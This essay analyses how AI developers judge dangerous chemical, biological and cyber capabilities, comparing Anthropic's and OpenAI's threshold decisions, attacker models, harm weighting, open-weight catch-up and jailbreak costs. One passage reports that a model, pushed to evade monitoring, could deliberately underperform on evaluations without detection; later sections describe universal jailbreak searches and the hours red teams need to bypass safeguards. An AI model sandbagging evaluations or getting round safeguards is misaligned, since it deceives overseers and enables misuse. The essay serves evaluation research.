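With only three chemists, each score matters a great deal. If the scores were 3, 3 and 0, the median would be 3 but the average would be 2. The chemist who gave the 0 might have been the only one to see that the model's answers were poor, might have asked about a topic on which it is weak, or might have been less good at prompting it. Such a wide disagreement is a reason to have more chemists test the model, because the result may depend heavily on who prompts it.

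Anthropic's case that the model hadn't reached CB-2 again focused on what the experts couldn't get from it. The model kept returning to the same design however they prompted it, and it missed how errors build up over a long project. It almost never invented references any more, but it sometimes misreported what real papers had found. Its laboratory plans included guesses without caveats and ignored stated limits on space and staff. Reviewers also found some quantities wrong by a factor of ten or more.

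Hard-to-catch errors matter here because of how Anthropic defines CB-2. If only a leading specialist would notice that a plan is wrong, a team still needs one to rely on the model safely, even if the model does most of the work.

Better prompts and scaffolds made some of these failures less serious, but Anthropic reports that the gaps in ideas and knowledge "remain even with persistent effort". This is the best evidence in the card that the elicitors had reached a real limit of the model. It would be stronger if Anthropic had also reported how many hours the elicitors spent and shown that the results had stopped improving.

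The result is also uncertain because the experts generally used an earlier helpful-only version of the model, and Anthropic suspects that this version's weaknesses were somewhat worse than the final model's. Anthropic kept its verdict because it saw similar weaknesses in the final model, but the difference made it modestly less confident. An attacker who removed the final model's safeguards might get better results than the panel did.

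Independent reviewers of the published evidence agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably falls short of CB-2. They mainly objected that the decision depended too much on subjective judgements by a small group, possibly fewer than ten experts, three of them for chemistry. They also objected that Anthropic had disclosed no outside assessment of chemical and biological risk, although METR had examined the model's abilities in AI research.

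Panel size matters especially for an expert-only capability. Suppose one in ten qualified experts could get world-class help from the model, and Anthropic had picked its panel at random from all qualified experts. The chance that a panel of *n* people includes nobody who could get such help is 0.9^*n*, which is about 73% for three people and 39% for nine. Anthropic would need 29 people to bring it below 5%. A small panel can show that most experts don't get such help, but it could easily miss a minority who do.

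Outside organisations helped with individual tests, but that did not amount to checking the conclusion Anthropic drew from all of them together. Frontier Design Group worked on the exercise in which biologists teamed up with language-model experts. Seven of the nine participants who gave a rating thought the task would have been impossible without the model. Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, graded two automated tests.

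The reviewers also suspected that Anthropic had under-elicited the model on one of Dyno's tests, which involved designing RNA sequences. The model had two hours of tool use and a million tokens for each attempt. In a second version, it had 24 hours, two million tokens and eight graded reports from earlier attempts by Mythos Preview, and it improved on every measure. The first set-up had therefore understated what the model could do, although we can't tell how much of the gain came from the larger budget and how much from the reports.

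A higher score on this test probably wouldn't have changed the decision. Anthropic already thought the model matched the top performers among the 57 people who had taken the test, and it treats success on it as necessary but not sufficient for designing dangerous sequences. The decision depended much more on the exercises with people, so a larger and more varied panel would have been more useful than a larger token budget.

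### OpenAI acts before it is sure

OpenAI made its decision about Astra in two stages over less than a month. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capability. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and internal tests from the previous few days. All its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had been at High or below.

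At this point OpenAI was still testing the model and had not decided that it was Critical. But because OpenAI couldn't rule that out, it paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and started monitoring everything the model did as an agent, including during training and testing.

On 1 September OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had reached the Critical threshold. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a new version with 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on this version than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens. While working on these tasks, Astra also found and used two previously unreported flaws.

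OpenAI's experts then led assessments of Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra found previously unknown flaws in both and combined them into working attacks. In the browser, it got past the barrier meant to isolate web content from the rest of the computer. In the operating system, it started with an ordinary account and gained full control.

These results are much stronger than a high benchmark score, because they involve real software and flaws that Astra could not have learned about from published reports. *Path to Astra* doesn't give the number of experts, the time they spent or how the work was divided between them and the model, so it is unclear how much the experts contributed. They may have only provided the target and the tools, or they may also have pointed Astra towards promising parts of the code.

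This matters because both conditions for the Critical threshold concern what the model can do on its own. One of them also requires "many" hardened systems, and these examples cover only one browser and one operating system. OpenAI cites its wider investigation for the overall conclusion, so it may have had evidence beyond these two examples.

Later outside tests support part of the claim. Astra took over the network in AISI's Zero Energy simulation when given only an objective, but it did not succeed against fully hardened targets in Irregular's assessment. There is now better evidence that Astra can work without an expert than that it can defeat the best-defended systems.

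OpenAI released Astra despite the Critical designation, but kept its most advanced cyber abilities for a smaller group. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published two days later, described Astra as the most capable model the company had ever broadly deployed.

### Did an expert's success or an expert's failure decide?

OpenAI based its finding on successes, so once Astra had broken into the browser, other elicitors' failures could not reverse it. OpenAI took the August precautions, by contrast, because it could not show that the model was safe enough.

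Anthropic gave the experts' failures more weight than their successes. The panels got specialist help from Mythos 5, and the generalist teams did surprisingly well with it. But nobody got a steady supply of new ideas or reliable strategic judgement from the model, and Anthropic concluded that these gaps kept it below the threshold. That makes the verdict more sensitive to the choice of elicitors, since better ones might have succeeded where the panels failed.

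Part of the difference comes from the wording of the two thresholds. CB-2 covers the whole path from designing a weapon to using it. A model that could replace the specialist at nine of ten stages would still not meet the threshold if the team needed the specialist for the tenth. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level by meeting either of two conditions.

Success is also easier to prove in cybersecurity than in biology. Testers can safely check whether a cyberattack works by running it on their own machines. Anthropic could not test whether Mythos 5's biological designs would work, so it had to rely on experts' opinions, and even a design that would work might have convinced only some of them. Tests for biological weapons may therefore never produce a success as clear as Astra's, which makes it risky to wait for one.

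Anthropic thought Mythos 5 might already replace world-class experts in a few areas, so it would have had trouble saying it could rule out CB-2. Under a rule like the one OpenAI used in August, that doubt would have been enough to require the higher level's precautions. If OpenAI's rule had instead required a model to be able to replace scarce specialists through an entire operation, Astra's attacks on the browser and operating system might not have been enough by themselves.

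Anthropic does sometimes act without proof. It finds it hard to say confidently whether its models have reached the lower threshold, CB-1, and treats them as if they have. For CB-2, it required more certainty before applying the label, but it strengthened the safeguards on Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 anyway. The two companies therefore differed less in their actions than in their verdicts. The label still matters because a company's formal commitments depend on it, whereas Anthropic presented its additional restrictions on the two Mythos models as a choice.

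Decisions that rest on a model's failures may also become harder to defend because the model could be failing on purpose. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being caught. If experts fail to elicit an ability from a similar model in the future, that failure would therefore be weaker evidence that the model lacks it. The finding doesn't cast doubt on the Critical designation, since a model can't fake a working attack by trying less hard. Anthropic reports that its monitoring found no deliberate underperformance by Mythos 5.1, but this is reassuring only to the extent that the monitoring would have detected it.

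## How far should a capability count if few people can unlock it?

Suppose five specialists get a new model to do something dangerous after three months of work, while everyone else who tries fails. The developer has to decide whether the model has reached a capability threshold. The developer could count the capability fully because somebody has elicited it, or count it only if a relevant attacker, meaning someone the developer has good reason to worry about, could elicit it too. A more lenient rule would count it only if ordinary users could. The developer could also weight the capability by the harm it is likely to cause, in which case one that few people can unlock would usually count only slightly.

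### If anyone has elicited it

Barnett and Thiergart argue that security measures must at least guard against every capability that an evaluation has demonstrated. They would go further, because a demonstration is only a lower bound on what a model can do, but they say nobody can be certain how much further.

This rule doesn't require guessing who the attackers are or how skilled they might be. A developer with a release date to meet can't dismiss the result by deciding that the five specialists were unusually clever. An expert's success can also be an early warning, because people who know what to ask and can judge the answers will often elicit a capability before anyone else does. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) describes how other users might catch up. If someone outside the company discovers a technique that greatly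 improves a released model and needs only ordinary access, many users would suddenly gain abilities that had never gone through safety testing.

But the specialists' result depends on more than the model. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) makes this point about measured rates of harmful behaviour, which depend on the model, the elicitation procedure, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling method. Changing any of the last four can change the rate while the model stays the same. In an extreme case, a virologist could dictate a method to a model and get it back neatly typed, and it would be silly to call that a dangerous capability of the model.

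Shah and colleagues also point out that there is always some further way to improve a model's performance on a task, so elicitation has no natural stopping point. If every success counts, however much help it took, whether a model crosses the threshold depends partly on how persistent the testers were. A developer with excellent testers would cross it sooner than a careless rival with an identical model, and so would have a reason to test less well. Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) warn in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* that overly strict evaluations can restrict useful models needlessly and can make people less likely to trust evaluations when a real danger appears.

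Supporters of the rule can answer part of this by counting only what the elicitor could not have done without the model. The virologist's dictation would then not count, and the specialists' success would count only if they would otherwise have failed or taken much longer. The incentive to test badly would remain, which is a reason to have outsiders do some of the testing.

The rule that a capability counts once anyone has elicited it applies equally whether five people could repeat the result or five million could. That is hard to accept if the resulting safeguards block many legitimate users. The rule works better as a presumption, under which the capability counts unless the developer can explain why no attacker could elicit it.

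### If a relevant attacker could elicit it

OpenAI's framework and the EU Code of Practice compare testers with the attackers in a company's risk scenarios, and most published approaches do something similar. This comparison makes the test relevant to the danger it is supposed to measure.

Human-bounding elicitation compares the red team (a group that plays the attacker) with real attackers on labour and skill. Clymer, writing for Redwood Research, gives the example of a red team of 100 full-time contractors. The team probably outnumbers the lone-wolf terrorists who might use the model, and each contractor is probably more skilled than any of those terrorists. If the contractors can't elicit a capability, the terrorists presumably can't either.

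A hundred contractors could not outdo everyone who works on open-source AI, but they can read whatever that community publishes, so they should keep up with lone attackers who read the same things. Clymer wants developers to repeat their tests as scaffolds and training methods improve. Retesting only works while the model stays on secure servers, because a developer can't take back weights it has already released.

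It is less clear how far testers should go beyond the attackers they represent. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) suggest matching the effort to the attacker. Limited elicitation may be enough when the attacker is unsophisticated. For the most capable attackers, testers should keep improving prompts, scaffolds and fine-tuning until the gains begin to shrink.

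Barnett and Thiergart say evaluators must be better than attackers at finding dangerous capabilities, and they think it extremely likely that current evaluations miss some. Shah and colleagues aim for an effort "comparable to what a motivated bad actor would carry out". They consider exceeding the attacker's effort in both quality and quantity, but call this "likely too conservative and not a good use of effort for improving safety". They leave open how much effort is right.

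Barnett and Thiergart's case is stronger when there are many attackers. Suppose a test team has a 20% chance of finding a dangerous method, and each of ten attacking teams has the same chance. If the teams' chances are independent, the probability that at least one attacking team finds the method is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. The probability that the testers miss it and an attacker finds it is 0.8 × 0.89, or about 71%. So testers who are only as good as each attacker will often miss a method that one of the attackers finds. The figure would be much lower if the teams all thought alike, because the attackers would then tend to miss whatever the testers had missed.

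Testers can make up some of this difference without doing ten teams' work. With a helpful-only model, for example, they don't have to spend time getting round refusals. For safeguard testing, Shah and colleagues recommend giving the red team extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the defences, because a real attacker might put in much more effort. The two papers may therefore disagree more about how many hours testers should spend than about whether they need such advantages.

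### Which attackers are relevant?

The relevant-attacker rule depends on the quality of the developer's list of attackers, and states are the hardest attackers to include. Barnett and Thiergart note that information about states' capabilities is classified, so outsiders can infer only a limited amount. Goemans and colleagues add that a state may have its own database of unpublished software flaws and use it to fine-tune a model better than any evaluator could.

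Goemans and colleagues propose a shortcut that would be a mistake for expert-only capabilities. They advise developers to evaluate at least the "easiest" scenarios, which require the least sophisticated capabilities. In their main example, the model must not raise a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice. They argue that if the model can't enable these scenarios, other areas of high concern are unlikely.

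This makes sense for a model that works alone, since one that fails an easy attack will usually fail a harder one. But when a model helps people, an expert can supply what it lacks, and so may succeed with a model that is useless to a beginner.

Cautious assumptions about one kind of attacker don't protect against another kind. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) focuses on a novice and deliberately assumes that the novice benefits from the highest plausible number of answers per day. This leaves a margin for error about novices, but it doesn't cover a trained biologist who needs only a few answers and knows exactly which to ask for.

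Goemans and colleagues suggest dealing with under-elicitation by setting capability thresholds low enough that a model scoring below them isn't dangerous even if attackers do somewhat better with it than the testers did. This margin works when the elicitation gap is modest. But if only highly skilled people can elicit a capability, the testers could score zero while the best attackers score high, and no margin on the score would account for that.

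CSIS offers a better way to choose the attackers. It pictures actors on ladders trying to reach a gate, and judges them by how far they still have to climb and whether the model can supply the missing rungs. The most skilled attacker may therefore not be the most relevant one. A state weapons laboratory may already have the skills it needs, while a biologist from a neighbouring field may lack two steps and get both from the model.

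One of CSIS's examples is an experiment published in August 2026. Researchers used AI models trained on genetic sequences to propose thousands of genomes for viruses that infect only bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300, and 16 worked. CSIS stresses that this took expert researchers, specially fine-tuned models and extensive laboratory screening, so it is poor evidence that a novice will soon do something similar with a dangerous virus. But the same kind of model could add to what a well-resourced laboratory or a skilled insider can already do. CSIS wants tests to compare what novices, experts, organisations and states can each accomplish with and without a model.

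Sophisticated attackers may also not bother with the model. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that as long as AI systems don't greatly exceed human abilities, such attackers may find it easier to pursue their goals directly than to elicit the capability. That would change if a model offered them something new or made an attack cheap enough to repeat on a large scale. Automation can make a model worth the effort even if it is worse than a human expert.

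### If ordinary users could elicit it

The best argument for looking only at ordinary users is that most people who want to do terrible things don't know how. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, David Manheim, who founded an organisation that works on existential risk, says that "most people don't want to do terrorism". According to the article, those who do rarely have the biological expertise to make a lethal weapon. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worries about what happens when AI can supply that expertise. He thinks there may be many people who are malicious but otherwise average, and that if they have an easy way to kill millions, sooner or later one of them will use it.

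On this view, a capability that still requires an expert changes little, because the need for expertise still keeps out most would-be attackers. The rule is also fairly easy to test, since evaluators can recruit ordinary people in large numbers but may struggle to find ten specialists in one pathogen.

However, some of the best-known attackers had rare expertise. Bruce Ivins, whom the FBI suspected of sending the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001, was a biodefence researcher at a US Army laboratory. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995, had trained scientists among its members. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report from the research organisation GovAI, cites an estimate that the cult spent about $60 million on weapons of mass destruction. A rule that counted only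 what ordinary users can unlock would ignore the help a model could give to attackers like these.

The rule would also delay safeguards. Skilled people could have been using the capability for months by the time a trial with ordinary users detected it, and one of them might have turned the method into a tool for everyone else. The trials with novices suggest that ordinary users sometimes fail because of problems that a page of good advice might fix.

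Defenders of the rule might reply that employers and laboratories can monitor trained scientists because there are few of them, while nobody can monitor every customer of a chatbot. This argument is more reassuring in biology than in hacking, where a skilled attacker needs little more than a computer. Developers could also add a safety margin by starting safeguards when people with some training succeed. But they would then have to decide how much training to allow for, and therefore which skilled people count as relevant attackers.

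### Weighting by expected harm

Instead of drawing a line between attackers who matter and attackers who don't, a developer can count everybody and weight each group. The harm that a model adds in a year is then

*E* = Σ *N* · *a* · *u* · *H*

where the sum runs over the actor tiers. *N* is the number of people in a tier, *a* is the chance that one of them attempts an attack in a given year, *u* is the uplift (the increase in the chance that an attempt succeeds) and *H* is the harm from a success.

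Published risk models have the same general form. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) combines the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that every step of the attack succeeds, and the resulting harm. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) adds a factor for how the developer releases the model and sorts cyber attackers into five tiers, from large numbers of low-skill attackers to nation-state-level operators.

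The table shows an example in which every successful attempt does the same harm. All the numbers are invented, including the attempt rate of one in a million.

| Actor tier | People | Yearly chance that one attempts | Uplift in success | Extra successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Practitioners | 50,000 | 0.000001 | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| Experts | 500 | 0.000001 | 0.3 | 0.00015 |

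The total is 0.00215 extra successes a year, or about one every 465 years. An expert gains 300 times as much from the model as a novice does, but there are 2,000 novices for every expert, so experts contribute only 7% of the total. If the model helped only experts, the total would be 0.00015. In this example, an expert-only capability would therefore count about a fourteenth as much as one that also helped the other two tiers.

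This is more informative than a yes or no because a developer can see that a large uplift for a few people may matter less than a tiny uplift for many, and that people with intermediate skill can matter as much as novices even though there are far fewer of them.

Righetti has made an estimate of this kind for attacks in which one to five people try to start an epidemic. In the scenario, future AI systems enable an extra 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to make a virus as complex as influenza, and help them plan an attack. Without new safeguards, the yearly chance that such an attack causes an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths would rise from about 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Righetti values the 12,000 additional deaths at about $100 billion, enough to qualify as severe harm under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*.

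Most of the increase comes from people with intermediate expertise. Righetti assumes there are about 150,000 biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience, 20% of whom could already make such a virus and 40% of whom could with the AI systems. Among 20 million people with relevant bachelor's degrees, the share rises from 1% to 11%. These graduates account for roughly 70% of the rise in attempts by people who could succeed, calculated by multiplying each group's size by the share who are able and by Righetti's attempt rates. The biologists account for little of the rise, although Righetti thinks each of them is several times as likely to try.

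### Where the calculation breaks down

A gap in attempt rates as large as Righetti's would change the ranking in the invented table. In Righetti's estimate without AI help, a biologist with a PhD is ten times as likely to attempt an attack as someone with a bachelor's degree. If the experts in the table were also ten times as likely to try as everyone else, their term would rise from 0.00015 to 0.0015 and become the largest of the three.

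The harm from a successful attack probably varies between attackers too. If an expert's attack did seven times as much damage as a novice's, experts would again contribute the most. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* calls one way this could happen "target uplift", the ability to attack larger, more valuable and better-defended victims. Gekker and colleagues give the example of a model that helps cybersecurity experts create weapons previously available only to states. But greater skill doesn't always mean greater harm. CSIS points out that the height of a gate represents how hard an outcome is to reach, not how bad it is. Crude ransomware in a hospital could do more damage than a sophisticated intrusion into a company that holds nothing important.

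The formula also leaves out how often each attacker tries. Suppose a hacker succeeds 10% of the time without a model and 40% with one, an uplift of 0.3. If the model also lets the hacker run 20 attacks instead of one, the expected number of successes rises from 0.1 to 8. The higher success rate alone would raise it only to 0.4. A skilled user who can direct many copies of a model at once might gain the most in this way.

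The formula fits states poorly because it assumes a large population in which one person in a million turns violent, whereas a government makes a decision and then puts hundreds of people to work on it. Suppose there are ten state programmes, each with a 5% chance of attempting an attack in a given year, and the model raises their chance of success by 5 percentage points. The model would then add 0.025 successful attacks a year, more than ten times the total for all three tiers in the table. These numbers are invented too, and nobody outside a few governments could replace them with good ones. Righetti leaves state programmes out and says they need a separate analysis.

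Experts may also gain little from the model because they were already capable without it, so a developer who knows only their success rate with the model can't use that rate in place of *u*. If the experts in the table succeed 30% of the time with the model and 28% without it, their uplift is 0.02, and their contribution falls to 0.00001.

A single success may also be enough to cause a catastrophe, and an expected value can hide this. A 1-in-10,000 chance of ten million deaths has the same expected harm as 1,000 certain deaths, but a government might reasonably do much more to avoid the first. If the invented total of 0.00215 successes a year stayed constant for 30 years, the chance of at least one success would be about 6%. If experts are the people who could cause the worst outcomes, developers who care mainly about those outcomes should therefore give experts more weight than the expected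 value implies.

Intent is probably the hardest input to estimate. The most serious kinds of attack are so rare that past cases are little help in estimating their rate, and the rate may change when the AI model changes. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) shows why the rate may change, using a theoretical model of an attacker who cares only about expected gain. Such an attacker doesn't attack at all if the chance of breaking in is below a certain level.

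If an attack costs $10,000 and would bring in $1 million, it is worth trying only when the chance of success is above 1%. A model that raises that chance from 0.5% to 2% provides an uplift of only 1.5 percentage points, but someone who would never have attacked without it now might. This reasoning applies better to ransomware gangs than to terrorists, who aren't after money. Still, Righetti doubles the attempt rate for the two less qualified groups when AI makes success more likely, and leaves the rate for biologists with PhDs unchanged.

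More uplift may not bring proportionally more harm. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be only twice as likely if a repeat of the laboratory trial with novices found a fivefold uplift. Perhaps they expected many such outbreaks to come from causes that novices' skill doesn't affect, such as laboratory accidents.

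Researchers can at least show how uncertain their estimates are. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) asks experts for a range for each input instead of a single number. A computer then repeatedly draws values from those ranges and calculates the risk, producing a spread of possible results. Righetti's similar simulation gave a 90% range of about 1,200 to 305,000 expected deaths a year with the AI systems. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed the work and gave a lower central estimate, 8,000 instead of 14,000, but an even wider range in relative terms.

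With a 250-fold range, a developer can't set a precise limit on expected harm and then check whether a model is below it. For this reason, Goemans and colleagues decline to use a numerical risk threshold. They write that linking evaluation results to one would suggest "a level of calculability and rigour that is currently not within reach".

The formula is more useful for deciding which attackers are relevant, because that doesn't require exact inputs. In the invented table, experts would become the largest contributors if they were seven times as likely to attack, if their attacks did seven times as much harm, or if there were 3,500 of them instead of 500. Smaller increases in all three together would have the same effect. A developer who wants to treat an expert-only capability as negligible needs evidence against each of these possibilities, and current estimates of intent and harm are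 far too uncertain to provide it.

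## Do expert-only capabilities stay expert-only?

The invented harm table gave each group of users a fixed uplift. But the skill floor can fall after a developer has finished testing, even if nobody changes the model. The most direct way this happens is packaging, in which an expert does the hard part once and turns the method into a tool, script or modified model that less skilled people only have to run.

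### From an expert's method to a tool

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that, during about a month of testing, Anthropic's researchers built some of their own skill into scaffolds that let the model turn software flaws into working attacks without human intervention. To find the flaws, they used a simple scaffold that they had already used with earlier models.

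Mozilla used Mythos Preview to defend its Firefox browser. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* credits Mozilla's progress to more capable models and to much better techniques for steering them and filtering out noise. Few organisations can build such a model, but anyone can copy a technique once somebody has written it down. AISLE's published scanner, which has its specialists' knowledge built in, makes technique available to others in a similar way.

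Biologists have also built expertise into tools. Chan and colleagues describe CRISPR-GPT, a group of language-model agents that plans gene-editing experiments and writes the protocols. Junior researchers used it to edit genes successfully. They had laboratories and some training, so the tool lowered the skill required from a specialist's to a junior scientist's, which is still well above a novice's.

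Experts can also package their work as a set of model weights. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genetic sequences, left viruses that infect humans out of its training data. Chan and colleagues report that other researchers partly undid this by fine-tuning the model, though they recovered only modest ability. Fine-tuning takes skill, but if someone publishes the resulting weights, other users only have to download them.

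Nobody seems to have measured how long it usually takes to turn an expert's first success into a package that others can use. Copying software takes minutes, so the delay depends mostly on whether the expert wants to share the method. A state laboratory would probably keep it secret, but a security researcher often has professional reasons to publish it, and a criminal can sell it.

In August 2025 Anthropic reported that someone who seemed unable to write complex malware without Claude had been selling ransomware kits for $400 to $1,200. In November it described a far more skilled group, which it believed the Chinese state was sponsoring. The group had built an attack framework around Claude Code and used it against about 30 organisations, succeeding in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for a handful of decisions.

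In the first case, a person with little skill made a product for people who might have even less. In the second, skilled people put much of their effort into a framework that they could then use against many targets. But criminals sold ransomware kits long before language models existed, so the first case isn't a clear example of an expert-only capability spreading. Anthropic can report only the misuse it catches, so these cases are poor evidence of how common either kind of misuse is.

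### Models that need less guidance

The minimum skill needed can also fall because a newer model does more of the work. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find serious flaws overnight and had a complete, working attack the next morning. RAND's trial with Claude Code and AISI's Zero Energy test are similar evidence, because the people running them gave the models no meaningful instruction in hacking.

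This change was fast. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, turned a set of Firefox flaws into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, announced in April, the new model succeeded 181 times. Carlini and colleagues say that Anthropic did not explicitly train it to do this, and that the ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. A developer could therefore reduce the skill needed for hacking without meaning to.

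The story about the engineers is an anecdote, though. Carlini and colleagues don't say how many engineers tried or how many got nothing. The engineers were also professionals at the company that built the model, with colleagues who knew it well, so they could lack security training and still be much better than the average user at eliciting its capabilities.

Models have also started to take over parts of the elicitor's job. In Anthropic's search for flaws, the model first ranked a program's files by how likely they were to contain something interesting. After the search, another copy of the model read the reports and discarded trivial ones. In AISLE's first test, by contrast, people chose where the small models should look.

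Professional contractors reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its rating of the flaw's severity in 89% of them, so a novice who can't tell an important flaw from a minor one could often rely on that rating. Relying on the model works less well when nobody can easily check its output, as the chemists who tested Mythos 5 found when it gave invented quantities with full confidence.

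Replacing the expert with more runs still costs money. Anthropic ran its scaffold about a thousand times on the operating system OpenBSD, for less than $20,000 in total. The run that found the most serious flaw cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. An attacker hoping for a similar result should therefore budget for the whole search.

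### How quickly do open-weight models catch up?

A company that runs a model on its own servers can monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model, but it loses these controls once it releases the weights. The time an open-weight model takes to match the best closed one is therefore roughly how long defenders have before the same capability is available without these controls.

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that this lag had averaged four months since January, using an index that combines many benchmarks. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag for cyber capabilities alone at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. AISI warns against applying its result to other capabilities, so it is not a sound basis for predicting when open-weight models will match Mythos 5 in biology.

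AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well on 70 short cyber tasks as Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On The Last Ones, a long simulated network attack, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI has fewer long tests and trusts that comparison less.

Other estimates for cyber are similar. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports an April estimate of a 5.7-month lag by the research firm Lyptus. Mantell and Stewart (2026) estimated six to seven months in *The Epoch Brief* in October. By then the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, had scored 160 on Epoch AI's cyber index. Mythos Preview had scored 165 in April, and GPT-6 Astra had reached 171.

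These lags could be underestimates. *How far behind are open models* compares public and private benchmarks and suggests that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applied to Epoch AI's estimate of four months, the true lag would be closer to eight. AISI may have slightly overestimated the lag, because its testers made no special effort to elicit the open-weight models' best performance.

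A past lag also doesn't reliably predict future ones. AISI says its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. Kimi K3, a Chinese model from July, had not done so. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it significantly below the most recent leading models.

If only an expert can elicit a capability from a closed model, an equally capable open-weight model may require just as much expertise. But access becomes easier immediately. Safeguards hardly hindered AISI's tests of the open-weight models, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3's safeguards did not block offensive cyber work. An expert can also fine-tune the weights and share the resulting model.

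Open-weight models are often cheaper too. AISI estimates that a run of 100 million tokens on its simulated networks cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model got less far on The Last Ones than the other two. Expensive hardware may also soon be unnecessary. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a finding from August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match leading models within a year.

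One experiment shows several of these routes working together. Software companies often publish security fixes before the fixes reach users, and a skilled attacker can use a fix to work out the flaw it repairs. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, write that this used to take considerable time and expertise, or special access to a leading model. Epoch AI's researchers had GLM-5.3 try it in a sandbox with no internet connection. The model produced working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each, with no human input.

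Epoch AI published the result at the end of October, less than seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and withheld it from the public because of such abilities. Z.ai had also delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights, but Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the planned delay was only two weeks, for testing and stronger controls.

Mozilla writes in *The zero-days are numbered* that browser makers had aimed to make attacks so expensive that only those with "functionally unlimited budgets" could afford them. A price of $1,000 is far below that, although an attack of this kind stops working once users install the fix. The same method failed on Google's Chrome browser, but Bogaart and colleagues think better prompting or a stronger model might change that. The $1,000 also excludes the researchers' work in designing the experiment. A novice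 starting from nothing would have to pay more, but perhaps not if they had the researchers' finished set-up.

### What safeguards add to the price

On closed models, safeguards can raise the skill floor again. In July 2026, a Berkeley non-profit that researches AI security measured the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, which it defined as a method that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. Finding one cost about $58 on one leading model and $278 on another. On two others, the same search had found nothing after costing more than $14,200.

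The testers had their own software for combining known techniques, and people who knew how to use it. They warn that their figures are a rough measure of difficulty, not a price anyone would pay. A fully automatic search also succeeded on the two weaker models, but expert guidance made success far more likely. The $14,200 is the cost of a single search. Another team might have succeeded for less, or spent ten times as much and failed.

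AISI's red team measures how hard a model's safeguards are to bypass by the hours it takes. In December 2025, AISI reported that its experts took minutes to find a universal jailbreak for one generation of models and several hours for a later one. In May 2026, the New York Times reported, in a story carried by The Indian Express, that the team needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot and that AISI had found major gaps in every leading model it had tested. Safeguards seem to be improving, but several hours of work by a few specialists is a small obstacle for a well-funded group.

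The effort needed to defeat a safeguard depends on who is trying and what they have been given. Suppose an expert needs six hours to find a method, and a novice who doesn't know which approaches are promising works 50 times more slowly. The novice would need 300 hours, and most novices would give up. If the expert posts the method, the next person might need ten minutes to defeat the same safeguard.

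A method that costs $14,000 to find costs $14 each if 1,000 people share the expense, so a single price can be misleading. The Frontier Model Forum has drafted a rating system that scores how easy a jailbreak is to discover separately from how easy it is to deploy. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* reports that the draft also scores how much capability the jailbreak unlocks and how many kinds of task it works on.

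A developer can block a shared method. AISI reports the methods it finds to the companies for this purpose, and a method that thousands of people use is easier to notice than one a small team keeps to itself. Safeguards are therefore probably better at stopping easy, popular methods than secret ones, and so more useful against novices than against states. Persistence can also replace some skill. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that tests by the start-up Gray Swan found safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakening under sustained pressure.

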